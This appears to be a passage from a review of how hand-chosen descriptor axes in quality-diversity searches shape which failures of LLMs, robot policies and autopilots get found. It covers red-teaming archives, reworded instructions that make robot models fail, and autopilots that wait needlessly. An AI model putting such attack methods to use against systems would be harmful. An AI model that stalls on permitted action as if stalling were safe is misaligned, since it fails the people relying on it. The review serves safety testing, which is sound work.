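Padding four steps that average 0.6 with four that average 0.9 raises the average by 0.15. It can't raise the lowest mark, because the worst step is still there. A developer who reads this knows what to change. Mitra makes a similar case for his labelled cells, which a safety team can sort and assign without first working out what a set of prompts has in common.

Fixed axes also let testers compare models. Manifold of Failure applies one grid to three models. Severity exceeds 0.5 in 370 of the 394 filled cells for Llama-3-8B, in 146 of 227 for GPT-OSS-20B, and in none for GPT-5-Mini. These counts would be hard to compare if each model had its own axes. The comparison still covers only what the grid measures, so the counts would miss a weakness outside it, even one that all three models share.

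Regulators and customers tend to ask about particular harms. A developer with a risk axis can answer a question about self-harm by looking at one row. When an algorithm groups similar texts, the group has no name until somebody reads the texts and names it. A regulator can also dispute a named list by pointing to a hazard it omits.

Known hazards also usually keep producing failures after a model has been repaired. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of its archives, and the success rate of attacks from three held-back archives fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. When they repeated the whole search on the repaired model with the same axes, the success rate rose back to 39 per cent. A team that had moved on to exotic hazards after the first repair would have missed those failures. The training also helped against attacks from a different red-teaming method,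 whose success rate fell from 14 per cent to zero, so repairs based on a fixed list of hazards can give some protection beyond that list.

All this supports using known-hazard axes to measure how a system copes with dangers that people already care about. It does not show that the list of hazards is complete, and teams tend to check completeness with material drawn from the list itself. Twenty volunteers with backgrounds in security and related fields reviewed the two taxonomies in *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of security risks for AI agents. All of them agreed that the first covered its subject well, and 95 per cent agreed that the second did. They also sorted 11 scenarios without seeing the intended labels, and agreement was high, at 0.90 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But each scenario had an intended label, so the exercise tested whether people can use the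 categories, not whether they would notice a gap. The researchers did ask the volunteers for missing risks, but they used the comments to refine definitions and examples "rather than to alter the high-level taxonomy".

*MirrorGuard* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, generated test tasks automatically, sorted them into eight classes of risk, and refined the classes until few tasks remained "Uncategorized". Adjusting the classes to fit the tasks is better than forcing tasks into a fixed list. Still, the tasks came from the project's own generator, so a good fit is little evidence that the classes cover harms the generator never produced. A team worried about blind spots should read the uncategorized tasks first, before redrawing the classes, because those are the tasks the earlier classes couldn't describe.

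## What do robotics and control experiments show?

Few researchers have measured how changing the axes affects a search for failures. The most direct evidence comes from Mazouni and colleagues, who compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz on the lander, the walker and the taxi. MDPFuzz is an existing tool that finds varied tests without hand-written axes. It slightly alters earlier test cases and keeps those that lead the agent through unfamiliar sequences of situations. They ran every method ten times with different random seeds, took the median, and sorted each method's results into the same kind of grid.

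| World | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more failures than random testing | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

### Varied landings, similar crashes

On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites ended with 189 per cent more failing cells than random testing, and novelty search with 138 per cent more. Both methods therefore found far more varied failures, as measured by the archive's axes.

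Mazouni and colleagues also measured how spread out the final states of the failed runs were, by averaging each failure's distance to its three nearest neighbours among the other failures. The failures from the two quality-diversity methods were up to 30 per cent less spread out than those from random testing.

The lander's axes describe only its first contact with the ground, but a craft that comes down beside the pad still has to glide over to it and can crash on the way. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the two methods found many different touchdowns followed by a collision with the same edge of the landscape. If so, one kind of crash appears in the archive as many different ones, because the axes leave out what happens after first contact.

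This is an interpretation, not a controlled test. Mazouni and colleagues don't report how many crashes happened at each edge, and they didn't repeat the lander search with axes that describe the end of the run. The number of failures may also explain part of the drop. If n points fill a region of d dimensions evenly, the typical distance to a near neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing. If the final states vary in three independent ways, the distances would fall to

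3^(−1/3) ≈ 0.69

of their former value, a drop of 31 per cent, even if the failures covered exactly the same region. With eight independent ways, the drop would be 13 per cent. Comparing equally large samples of failures from each method would remove this effect.

The taxi results are harder to explain by the number of failures alone. The final states of MDPFuzz's failures were up to 50 per cent more spread out than those from random testing, but MDPFuzz did not fill significantly more failing cells. It found 27 per cent fewer failures, which would raise the distances between final states by only about 11 per cent in three dimensions. The taxi's axes only count actions, and they apparently missed a difference in the final states.

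Mazouni and colleagues conclude from the lander results that final states alone are not enough to cover diverse faults. The reverse also seems true, since variety can increase greatly by one measure and not at all by the other.

### Four pairs of axes for one walker

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with four pairs of axes to see how much the descriptor matters, keeping the agent, the oracle and the number of tests the same. They drew the axes from a list of hand-designed measures in earlier work, such as the robot's distance from the goal, the angle of its body, the force at its joints, and how often both legs leave the ground.

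Novelty search found anywhere from about 90 per cent more failures than random testing to about 20 per cent fewer, while MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 per cent more. MAP-Elites did best with distance and body angle as descriptors, but novelty search did better with another pair, so a tester can't rank descriptors without specifying the algorithm.

MAP-Elites probably gives steadier results because it uses fitness, which novelty search lacks. A course of pits and stumps that nearly tripped the walker is a good starting point for finding one that does trip it, and MAP-Elites keeps that course even when the descriptor carries little information about falling. If novelty search's axes mostly reflect different ways of walking successfully, it will use its tests to collect unusual but successful walks.

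Mazouni and colleagues give a similar explanation, but add that the axes must capture some diversity. All four pairs did, since experts had designed them to describe walking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how MAP-Elites would perform with a pair unrelated to the task. The two algorithms also differ in ways other than their use of fitness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that difference.

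The number of failing cells relative to random testing hardly changed across the four pairs, and the spread of final failure states stayed within 11 per cent of the random baseline. But these figures don't show whether a fall found with one pair was missed with another. The experiment is good evidence that the descriptor changes how many faults a search finds, but weaker evidence that it changes which ones.

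### Axes that need no knowledge of the task

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, tried two axes that could be used in almost any environment. Each test case was a position in one of four small Atari-style games, and fifteen trained players continued from it. One axis measured how varied the situations the players encountered were, and the other measured how confident they were about their first move. Each cell kept the position that defeated the most players, provided at least one survived.

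For comparison, Betten and colleagues selected the 2,500 hardest positions without using cells. They had 20 other players try both sets and counted the distinct situations that arose per test.

| Game | 2,500 hardest positions | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |

The archive helped in three games but not in Breakout. Betten and colleagues suggest that either the general axes describe Breakout badly or the game is so simple that the hardest positions were already varied, and their data fit both explanations.

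With general axes, the tester doesn't have to list hazards, but the archive leaves out everything specific to the game. In Seaquest, a submarine can run out of oxygen or hit a fish. These two failures would share a cell if the players were equally confident and their games varied equally. Counting distinct situations is a useful check from outside the archive, but it doesn't count causes of defeat either.

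### Robots that work with people

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied MAP-Elites to shared autonomy, where a robot infers what its human operator is trying to do and helps. The search varied the surroundings and the human's actions together, and it explored the possible scenarios better than random sampling or a search for the worst case alone. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, made the search more efficient by training models to predict how the human and the robot would behave. They also extended the search to a task in which the human and the robot share a workspace, and reproduced the failures in real interactions.

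Reproducing a failure shows that it isn't a quirk of the simulator, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that the search never stored. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) gives the example of a robot arm that helps people steam vegetables. It works well with every participant in a user study and is then deployed in a home where the stove is far from the sink. An axis for that distance would show which layouts hadn't been tested, but someone has to think of it first. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Nikolaidis, point out in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* that the measures of diversity in this line of work came from the user.

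### Changing the instruction

More recent searches target vision-language-action policies, models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded instructions that make such a robot fail, such as "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" in place of an instruction to push a can.

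Srikanth and colleagues' archive has one axis with eight styles of wording, including slang, needless adverbs and step-by-step instructions. Five styles came from earlier work, and they added three after looking at instructions that had caused failures. The fitness is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate, so it peaks when the robot fails half the time and falls to zero when it always fails. They wanted to discourage wordings that no user would write.

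Srikanth and colleagues compared their search with two others. One asked a language model for paraphrases, and the other, Embodied Red Teaming, built on instructions that had already caused failures. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the new archive covered an average of 97 per cent of its eight styles, against 36 per cent for paraphrasing and 33 per cent for Embodied Red Teaming. But the other two methods were not designed to cover those styles. The three methods scored nearly the same (0.947, 0.963 and 0.951) on how little the instructions' wording overlapped, though the new archive did better on a measure based on sentence meaning.

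None of these measures records what the robot did wrong. Missing the can and knocking it over would compete for the same cell if the instructions shared a style. The axis also leaves out the scene.

Srikanth and colleagues' retraining experiments are an indirect test of whether the eight styles captured most of what matters. The researchers retrained three policies on the instructions from each method, then tested them on instructions the policies had not seen. If the eight styles did capture most of what matters, training on that archive should also help with instructions from Embodied Red Teaming. The figures are success rates on those instructions.

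| Policy | Before retraining | After training on the eight-style archive | After training on Embodied Red Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66.2% | 66.9% | 91.1% |
| π0.5 | 62.3% | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 18.1% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Training OpenVLA-OFT on the archive with 97 per cent coverage fixed almost none of these failures. The failures probably shared a feature that the eight styles don't capture. The other two policies improved about as much with either kind of training, so the gap may be specific to OpenVLA-OFT. Retraining is also an imprecise test, because training on paraphrases alone cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions from 97.4 to 62.2 per cent.

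### Changing the scene

Srikanth and colleagues avoided the LIBERO-Spatial tasks because the policies could solve them from the camera image alone. Rewording the instructions would have had little effect there. Zhao and colleagues used those same tasks, kept the instructions fixed and varied the scene through 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light and the colours. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.2 per cent of the standard tasks but in only 47.2 per cent of attempts in scenes found by this search. For π0.5, the figures were 98.4 and 38.0 per cent. A search over wordings would have missed these failures whatever its axes, because its test cases never changed the scene.

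Zhao and colleagues took their axes from the policy's internal activity instead of choosing hazards. They recorded this activity at the start of each attempt, before the robot had dropped or missed anything. The recording contained thousands of numbers for some models, and they reduced it to the two combinations that varied most across sample scenes, which formed a grid of 100 by 100 cells. These two axes captured about half of the variation in the activity, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may discard information relevant to the task. The sample scenes were small variations on the standard ones, so the axes reflect what varies near normal conditions.

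The researchers also checked variety with a second measure. They passed the opening image of each scene through a separate image model and computed the average distance between scenes. Their method's scenes were more varied than those from random changes or from a search for high failure rates alone. The variety was therefore not confined to the archive's axes, but this check concerns how scenes look. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a system that generates practice tasks for industrial robots, raises the same difficulty. It describes the challenge as finding which variations change what a policy must do, rather than how a scene looks.

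The fitness creates a blind spot of its own. The robot attempted each scene four times, and a scene where all four attempts failed scored zero, the same as one where all four succeeded. Zhao and colleagues did this on purpose, because they wanted successful attempts to train on. Suppose the robot fails 90 per cent of the time in some scene. The chance that it fails all four attempts is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

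so the search would most likely treat one of the worst scenes as worthless. A team that wants a record of dangers, not training material, would need a different score.

Here too, retraining gave mixed results. After training on the archive's scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 81.8 per cent of attempts in new scenes from the same search. In scenes from the search for high failure rates alone, its success rate rose only from 55.0 to 58.0 per cent, while a policy trained on that search's own scenes reached 69.2 per cent. The result was reversed for OpenVLA-OFT, which reached 75.8 per cent after training on the archive and 48.3 per cent after training on the other search's scenes. Averaged over all the test sets, each of the three policies that Zhao and colleagues tested did best after training on the archive.

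Other robot tests vary a single part of the problem. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail at grasping, inserting parts or opening drawers. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits camera images to change the lighting, add distracting objects or move things, and predicts the loss of performance without running the robot. Both tests could miss a failure that occurs only when an odd shape is combined with poor light.

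### What counts as variety

Researchers also measure variety at different stages of a test. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses prior knowledge of how a task tends to fail to choose where to test first. Compared with random testing, this method reduced testing effort by more than half and produced more diverse test cases. This supports starting from known hazards, but diverse test cases don't necessarily produce diverse failures, since many starting positions can lead to the same crash.

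*DreamTest* (2026) first counts new failures, then counts the distinct failure behaviours among them, so that small changes to one failure don't count as variety. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), which tests robots that move among people, uses three measures. Two compare written descriptions of the scenario and of the person's task, and the third compares the paths of the robot and the people. When the descriptions are the same, only the third can distinguish a robot that stopped from one that swerved.

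## What do driving tests and road incidents show?

Roads are easier to describe in numbers than kitchens, so driving software looks like a favourable case for hand-chosen axes. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to test a simulated car steered by a neural network that reads camera images. Every test case was a two-lane road across green grass on a clear day. Each road was drawn through a series of points, and the search changed the road by moving them.

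A run failed if the car left its lane. With w as the width of the lane and d as the car's distance from the lane's centre, the fitness was the smallest value of

w/2 − d

during the run. It is largest when the car stays in the middle and falls below zero when the car leaves the lane, so the search minimised it.

The four researchers chose the axes by looking at 40 randomly generated roads. Two of the team viewed each road, and they agreed on three features that people noticed: how smooth the turns were, how complex the road was and how many compass directions it covered. They then rated 400 more roads and looked for formulas that matched the ratings, settling on the radius of the sharpest turn, the number of turns and the number of directions. The correlations with the ratings were between 0.58 and 0.66. The number of turns had a correlation of 0.63, so it accounts for about 40 per cent of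 the variation in the corresponding ratings. The team also added two measures of the car's driving, the variation in its steering angle and its average distance from the centre of the lane.

This procedure is careful, but it can drop a difference that people have noticed. When Zohdinasab and colleagues used it on a program that reads handwritten digits, the raters noticed how smooth the strokes were. But they agreed on the smoothness ratings for only 66 per cent of the images, and no formula matched those ratings, so smoothness didn't become an axis. The raters added the tilt of the digit as a feature only when they met to discuss their disagreements. The roads rated in the driving study were also random ones, not roads on which the car had failed.

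### What two road features can separate

An archive with the number of turns on one axis and the sharpest turn on the other can separate failures on winding roads from those on nearly straight ones, and failures on hairpins from those on gentle bends. Failures in the same cell can still differ in many other ways. Suppose two roads each have three turns and the same sharpest radius. On the first, the car drifts into the oncoming lane at the sharpest turn. On the second, it gets round that turn, corrects too hard and runs onto the grass on the next straight. The two runs compete for the same cell, and the fitness doesn't distinguish them either, because d is the same on both sides of the lane.

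Zohdinasab and colleagues also coloured each cell by the share of its test runs that failed. With average lane position and steering variation as axes, the map had a clear region where failure was very likely, but with number of turns and sharpest turn it had none. They suggest that measures of behaviour may describe the conditions for failure better than measures of the road. That is plausible, but average lane position is close to the definition of failure, since a car that drives near the edge of its lane is more likely to leave it. A map with this axis can therefore predict failure well without helping a developer much to find the cause.

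The lane position and steering axes also gave the most failing cells, 53 on average. The search found 183 failures per run with this pair, so an archive that keeps one failure per cell would drop about 130 of them. Most of those may well repeat the stored failures, but the map can't show whether they do.

DeepHyperion avoids one of the earlier losses because its grid grows whenever a road falls outside the range seen so far. The search therefore doesn't put an unusually twisty road in the last cell.

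### Merging maps from two simulators

A simulator can also produce failures that wouldn't happen on a real road. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tried to filter these out by running the same tests in two simulators, which they call digital siblings. The axes of their archives were the number of turns and the sharpest curvature. They ran the DeepHyperion search five times in each simulator for each version of three lane-keeping networks, then ran every road from one simulator in the other.

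Each cell of the merged map holds the share of roads on which the car failed in one simulator multiplied by the share in the other, so its value is high only if the car often fails in both. In four of six comparisons, the merged map correlated better than either simulator's own map with failures in a third simulator, a close model of a real car at one-sixteenth scale.

The method suits a team that can run only a few road tests and wants to use them on failures likely to be real. But it can miss unknown failures. A failure that only one simulator can produce gets a product of zero, however often it happens there. This correctly excludes failures caused by a simulator's error, but it also excludes real failures when the other simulator leaves out the physics involved.

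The second problem comes from the axes. Two simulators can agree that a cell contains failures without agreeing on which roads cause them or why. Suppose a cell holds ten roads, and the car fails on the first five in one simulator and on the other five in the second. The merged value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although no road caused a failure in both. The value would also be 0.25 if the car failed on the same five roads in both simulators but for different reasons.

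Biagiola and colleagues also changed the rule for which run a cell keeps, in a way that helps rare failures. Once a cell holds a failing run, no later run can replace it, even a worse one. In the invented pedestrian archive, each cell receives 18 late-braking failures and 2 untimely restarts. If these arrive in random order, a restart comes first and keeps the cell in one cell in ten on average, even when late braking is always worse. Under the usual rule, restarts would then keep no cells.

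They then pooled the archives from their five searches and kept every stored run. If each search found the same mixture independently, the chance that a given cell holds at least one restart would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

So repeated searches with this rule could preserve an unexpected failure quite well. But the merged map shows only the share of failures in each cell, not their causes.

The researchers left traffic, pedestrians and bad weather out of their test roads to test lane-keeping alone. They point out that a tester could add axes for rain or the number of vehicles, and the test generator would then have to produce those conditions.

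### Does filling more cells find more faults?

An older experiment is one of the few to test this directly, though it used a very simple car. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted seven faults in a driving program and counted how many each testing method found. One fault halved the distance at which the car could see road markings, and another made it look for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking. The car had to find a target in a small network of streets without hitting anything or leaving its lane.

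The grid had three axes: the distances from the target to the previous junction, to the nearest obstacle and to the car's starting point. Each axis had six intervals, which made 216 cells. The guided method generated street maps at random but simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. The comparison method simulated every random map and had the same computing time.

| | Guided by the grid | Random |
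|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | about 170 of 216 | about 78 of 216 |
| Faults found per map, out of seven | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

Both methods found all seven faults, and Hawkins and Alexander did not consider the difference between them practically significant. On average, a guided map found slightly more faults than a random one but took longer to simulate. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults per map gives about 860 detections for the guided method (170 × 5.05) and 980 for the random one (218 × 4.50).

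In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied how much of the grid the tests covered, from 38 to 68 per cent. Coverage accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in how often the tests found a fault.

The faults may have been too easy for the experiment to show a larger effect. Hawkins and Alexander planted 20 faults and kept the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the program had many faults of its own. About a third of runs ended in an accident even with no planted fault switched on, so some detections were probably accidents with another cause.

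Two of the seven faults appeared only while the car was overtaking. The share of runs that found these faults was 16 percentage points higher with the guided method than with the random method, compared with 3 to 6 points higher for the other five. No axis measured overtaking, but one required long journeys, on which a car probably has to overtake more often. The axes helped expose two faults they were not designed to find.

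Hawkins and Alexander state that such a grid assumes all situations in one cell trigger the same faulty behaviour. Their method relied heavily on this assumption, because once a cell was filled, it discarded every later map in that cell without running it. If two maps shared the same three distances but differed in traffic, the method would miss any failure that occurred only in the second.

### Eight autopilots and the easy cases

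Many driving tests focus on the hardest situations, on the assumption that a car that passes them will also pass easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this assumption on eight openly available autopilots. Four are modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), with separate components that perceive the scene, plan and steer. The other four are end-to-end (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), with a trained model that turns sensor data into driving.

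Simulated traffic often causes crashes that no driver could avoid, so Li and colleagues first had to decide which tests were fair. They cite an analysis that found the other vehicles at fault in 151 of 192 accidents produced by an earlier test tool. An archive that ranks runs by severity could fill up with such crashes, since fault is rarely one of its axes.

They therefore used short situations with one conflict. The car under test must give way to a vehicle that approaches at the speed limit, and a third vehicle stands still beyond the point where their paths meet. The car can wait, or it can accelerate and go first. Going first is safe only if the approaching vehicle is at least a distance a away and the standing vehicle at least a distance f beyond the meeting point:

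a = (time the car needs to reach the meeting point) × (speed limit)

f = (distance the car needs to stop from the speed it has reached there).

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the meeting point, moves at 5 metres per second, and can accelerate at 2 and brake at 5 metres per second squared. It reaches the meeting point after 2.6 seconds at about 10.2 metres per second. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, a is about 36 metres and f is about 10.5 metres. These distances give the hardest test in which the car can still go first, and larger distances make the test easier.

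Li and colleagues varied the two distances in four settings, which were merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing a junction with either yield signs or traffic lights. They found these classes of failure:

| Class | What the car does | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Transition safety failure | Goes first when it should have waited, in borderline cases | All eight autopilots, in 0.8% to 71.5% of the tests in a setting |
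| Irrational safety failure | Passes a harder test and fails an easier one | Five autopilots, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests |
| Irrational overcaution | Waits although it could safely go | Apollo, in 12.7% of merging tests |
| Overall failure to make progress | Doesn't go, whatever the distances | Five autopilots, mostly when changing lanes |
| Overall safety failure | Has an accident or breaks a rule, whatever the distances | LGSVL and LMDrive, at junctions |

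At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight autopilots had transition failures in about half or more of the tests. The researchers chose tests near the border between waiting and going, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. The paper's table lists all of the autopilot LMDrive's failures at junctions as safety failures, but the text describes some of them as taking the wrong route.

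The irrational safety failures are the most relevant to archives. All four end-to-end systems produced them, but among the modular ones only Apollo did. A tester who ran only the hardest fair test and saw the car pass would have concluded that the easier ones were safe. A grid with the two distances as axes handles this better because it also keeps searching the easy cells. It needs to store passing runs too, because a reader can't tell that a failure at 50 metres is irrational without seeing that the car passed at 40.

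Some differences that changed the result would hardly occur to anyone as axes. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited, although the second vehicle should have made no difference. Li and colleagues also report from earlier work that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the whole scene is rotated on the map.

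The car's recent past can also affect whether it crashes. In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11 metres from the meeting point at 5 metres per second, reached 6.3 metres per second on the way, and got through safely. When the researchers started a new test from the position where it had reached that speed, with the other vehicle where it had been at that moment, the car accelerated more slowly and crashed. A descriptor made of the positions and speeds at that moment would put the safe run and the crash in the same cell.

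All eight autopilots had this kind of inconsistency when accelerating, and all but LGSVL had it when braking. The tester could add an axis for how the car reached its current state, but that history can vary in many ways.

### Cars that pass by standing still

Li and colleagues say that tests of driving software rarely address overcaution. Overcaution was common in their own results, if we count both classes of failure in which the car doesn't move when it should. Six of the eight autopilots had such a failure in at least one setting.

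An archive that scores runs by collision severity would miss every unnecessary wait, whatever its axes, because a car that never pulls out never hits anything and gets the best possible safety score in every cell. To catch these waits, the tester needs a fitness function that also counts lost progress, or a rule that marks an unnecessary wait as a failure. Even then, a collision at the same distances could replace a wait in its cell.

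Other drivers may not expect a car to stop for no visible reason, and some autopilots in the study didn't change lanes at all. A team that cares only about injuries might still accept such stops, since a stationary car seems safe.

### Three incidents on public roads

Three cases from public roads show what kinds of dimension a tester can leave out. None came from a quality-diversity archive, and outsiders don't know what grids, if any, the companies used in their own testing. The cases illustrate missing categories but don't measure how often archives hide them. The missing dimension is also easy to name after an accident.

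In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The Board found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. It concluded that the immediate cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone.

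The pedestrian archive has axes for speed and angle but not for where a person crosses, so a person on a crosswalk and a person far from one can share a cell. If the test generator ever placed pedestrians away from crosswalks, the archive might still have kept a crash there because it was severe. Even then, the grid wouldn't have shown that the location mattered.

In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's permits. In its recall notice to the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact.

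The missing dimension here is what the car does after first contact. A simulated test that ends at the collision can't record it, just as the lander's axes left out everything after touchdown. Crash typologies that sort accidents by the events leading up to the impact also omit it. If the simulation continued past the collision, testers could add an axis for the car's movement after impact, which would separate a car that stays where it is from one that drives away.

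The third case concerns school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while children are getting on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis after one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo issued a software recall in December. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 illegal passes during the school year. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

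A grid of distances and speeds doesn't distinguish a stationary bus with its stop arm out from a parked lorry, which a car may drive past. An oracle that looks only for collisions would also mark these runs as passes, because the cars didn't hit anyone. Li and colleagues note that most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light.

A "school bus" row would have been an obvious addition to any list of hazards, but one row might not have been enough. The car in Atlanta came from the side, stopped at first, and then drove around the front of the bus. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped. In Austin, Waymo cars continued to drive past school buses after a software update meant to correct the problem.

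## Can coverage or completeness figures reveal a missing axis?

The three road incidents came to light only after a car had hurt someone or broken the law. Coverage and the QD-score, the figures a test team usually has, cannot give an earlier warning of a missing axis, because both are calculated from the cells that the axes define.

In the pedestrian archive, coverage is 100 per cent whether late braking (cause A) is the only fault or the car sometimes also stops and moves off too early (cause B). When A is always more severe, the same runs fill the cells in both cases, so the QD-score is also the same. When the two causes are equally severe, B's runs make each cell's elite the best of 20 runs instead of 18. If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that raises the elite's expected score from 18/19 ≈ 0.947 to 20/21 ≈ 0.952, too small a rise for anyone to infer a second fault.

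Coverage does change once someone adds the missing axis. An axis for whether the car had stopped before contact doubles the number of cells to 200, and if every elite has cause A, coverage drops to 50 per cent. But an axis for the colour of the pedestrian's coat would also halve coverage if every simulated pedestrian wears grey, so a drop in coverage doesn't show that the new axis matters.

Coarse categories make full coverage easy. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) note that, by one of their measures, a database can reach full coverage with categories as general as driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere. They therefore treat completeness separately and ask two questions about it: whether the driving data contain everything relevant about the conditions in which the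 car is meant to operate, and whether the categories describe everything relevant in the data. If an axis is missing, the answer to the second question is no, whatever the coverage.

### How many samples before the list is complete?

Some researchers have tried to estimate what a list of categories still lacks. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, adapted the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random picture cards a collector must buy to own every card in the set. Their cards are kinds of traffic situation, such as a lane change or a car cutting in. The method works as follows:

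1. Sort recorded driving scenes into categories and count how often each category occurs.
2. Assume that one more category exists, with probability p_new, and scale the other probabilities down so that they all add up to 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenes at random until every category has appeared, including the assumed one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of scenes by which 95 per cent of the simulated collections were complete.

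A team that has recorded more scenes than that without finding a new category treats its list as complete for categories at least as common as p_new.

When the assumed category is much rarer than the known ones, a short calculation gives nearly the same answer. The chance of seeing a category of probability p at least once in n independent scenes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence,

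n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

In Hauer and colleagues' simulation, the required collection size was 2,991 with 15 known categories and 3,001 with 45. It was 46,007 with 30 categories when about half of them were rarer than 1 in 2,000, because collection also has to continue until the rarest known categories appear.

In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 scenes, more than the 46,561 they need, and conclude with 99 per cent probability that no new category with a probability of 0.0001 or more exists. Strictly, the calculation shows only that such a category, if it existed, would have appeared in the data with 99 per cent probability. It also applies to one category at a time. If 100 unknown categories each had a probability of 0.00001, the 50,000 scenes would be expected to miss about 61 of them, although together the 100 make up one scene in a thousand.

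The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent. They aren't when a car follows the same lorry for ten minutes and records many nearly identical scenes. MAP-Elites also breaks this assumption because it makes new tests from stored ones, so the calculation suits random tests and driving data better than a finished archive.

A missing axis is a more serious problem, because the method counts a new category only if the sorting step recognises it as new. Let r be the chance that it does. The probability of noticing the category in one scene is then r × p, and the required number of scenes becomes

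n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r × p).

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is 29,956 scenes. With r = 0, no number of scenes is enough. Cause B in the pedestrian archive accounts for one failure in ten, so 29 random failures would include it with 95 per cent probability. The team has 2,000 failures, but its two axes sort every B run under a speed and an angle already on the grid.

Hauer and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they point out that sorting data into hand-made categories prevents the discovery of new ones. Three of their four sets of frequencies are invented, and the fourth comes from American driving data that other researchers had sorted into six such categories. Their method also allows automatic sorting, but they warn that the number of groups then depends on how the algorithm measures distance.

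### More categories, less complete data

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried the method with categories formed by a neural network. Their data came from highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each three-second scene contained the positions and speeds of one target vehicle and up to eight surrounding vehicles. The network learned from 9,841 scenes, and the researchers built three catalogues, with 64, 128 and 253 categories. The table gives the number of scenes needed for 95 per cent confidence.

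| Probability of the assumed new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

If the assumed category has a probability of 0.001, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough for the catalogue of 64 categories but only about a third of what the catalogue of 128 requires, even though the traffic is the same. The increase probably comes from categories that contain a single scene. Each has a probability of about 1/9,841, or 0.0001, and takes nearly 30,000 draws to find again. In the bottom row, the assumed category is by far the rarest, so the size of the catalogue hardly matters.

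A team that wants to declare its data complete therefore has a reason to use few categories. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and warn that a catalogue with too few categories may group dissimilar scenes together. They also say that no reliable measure exists for choosing the right number.

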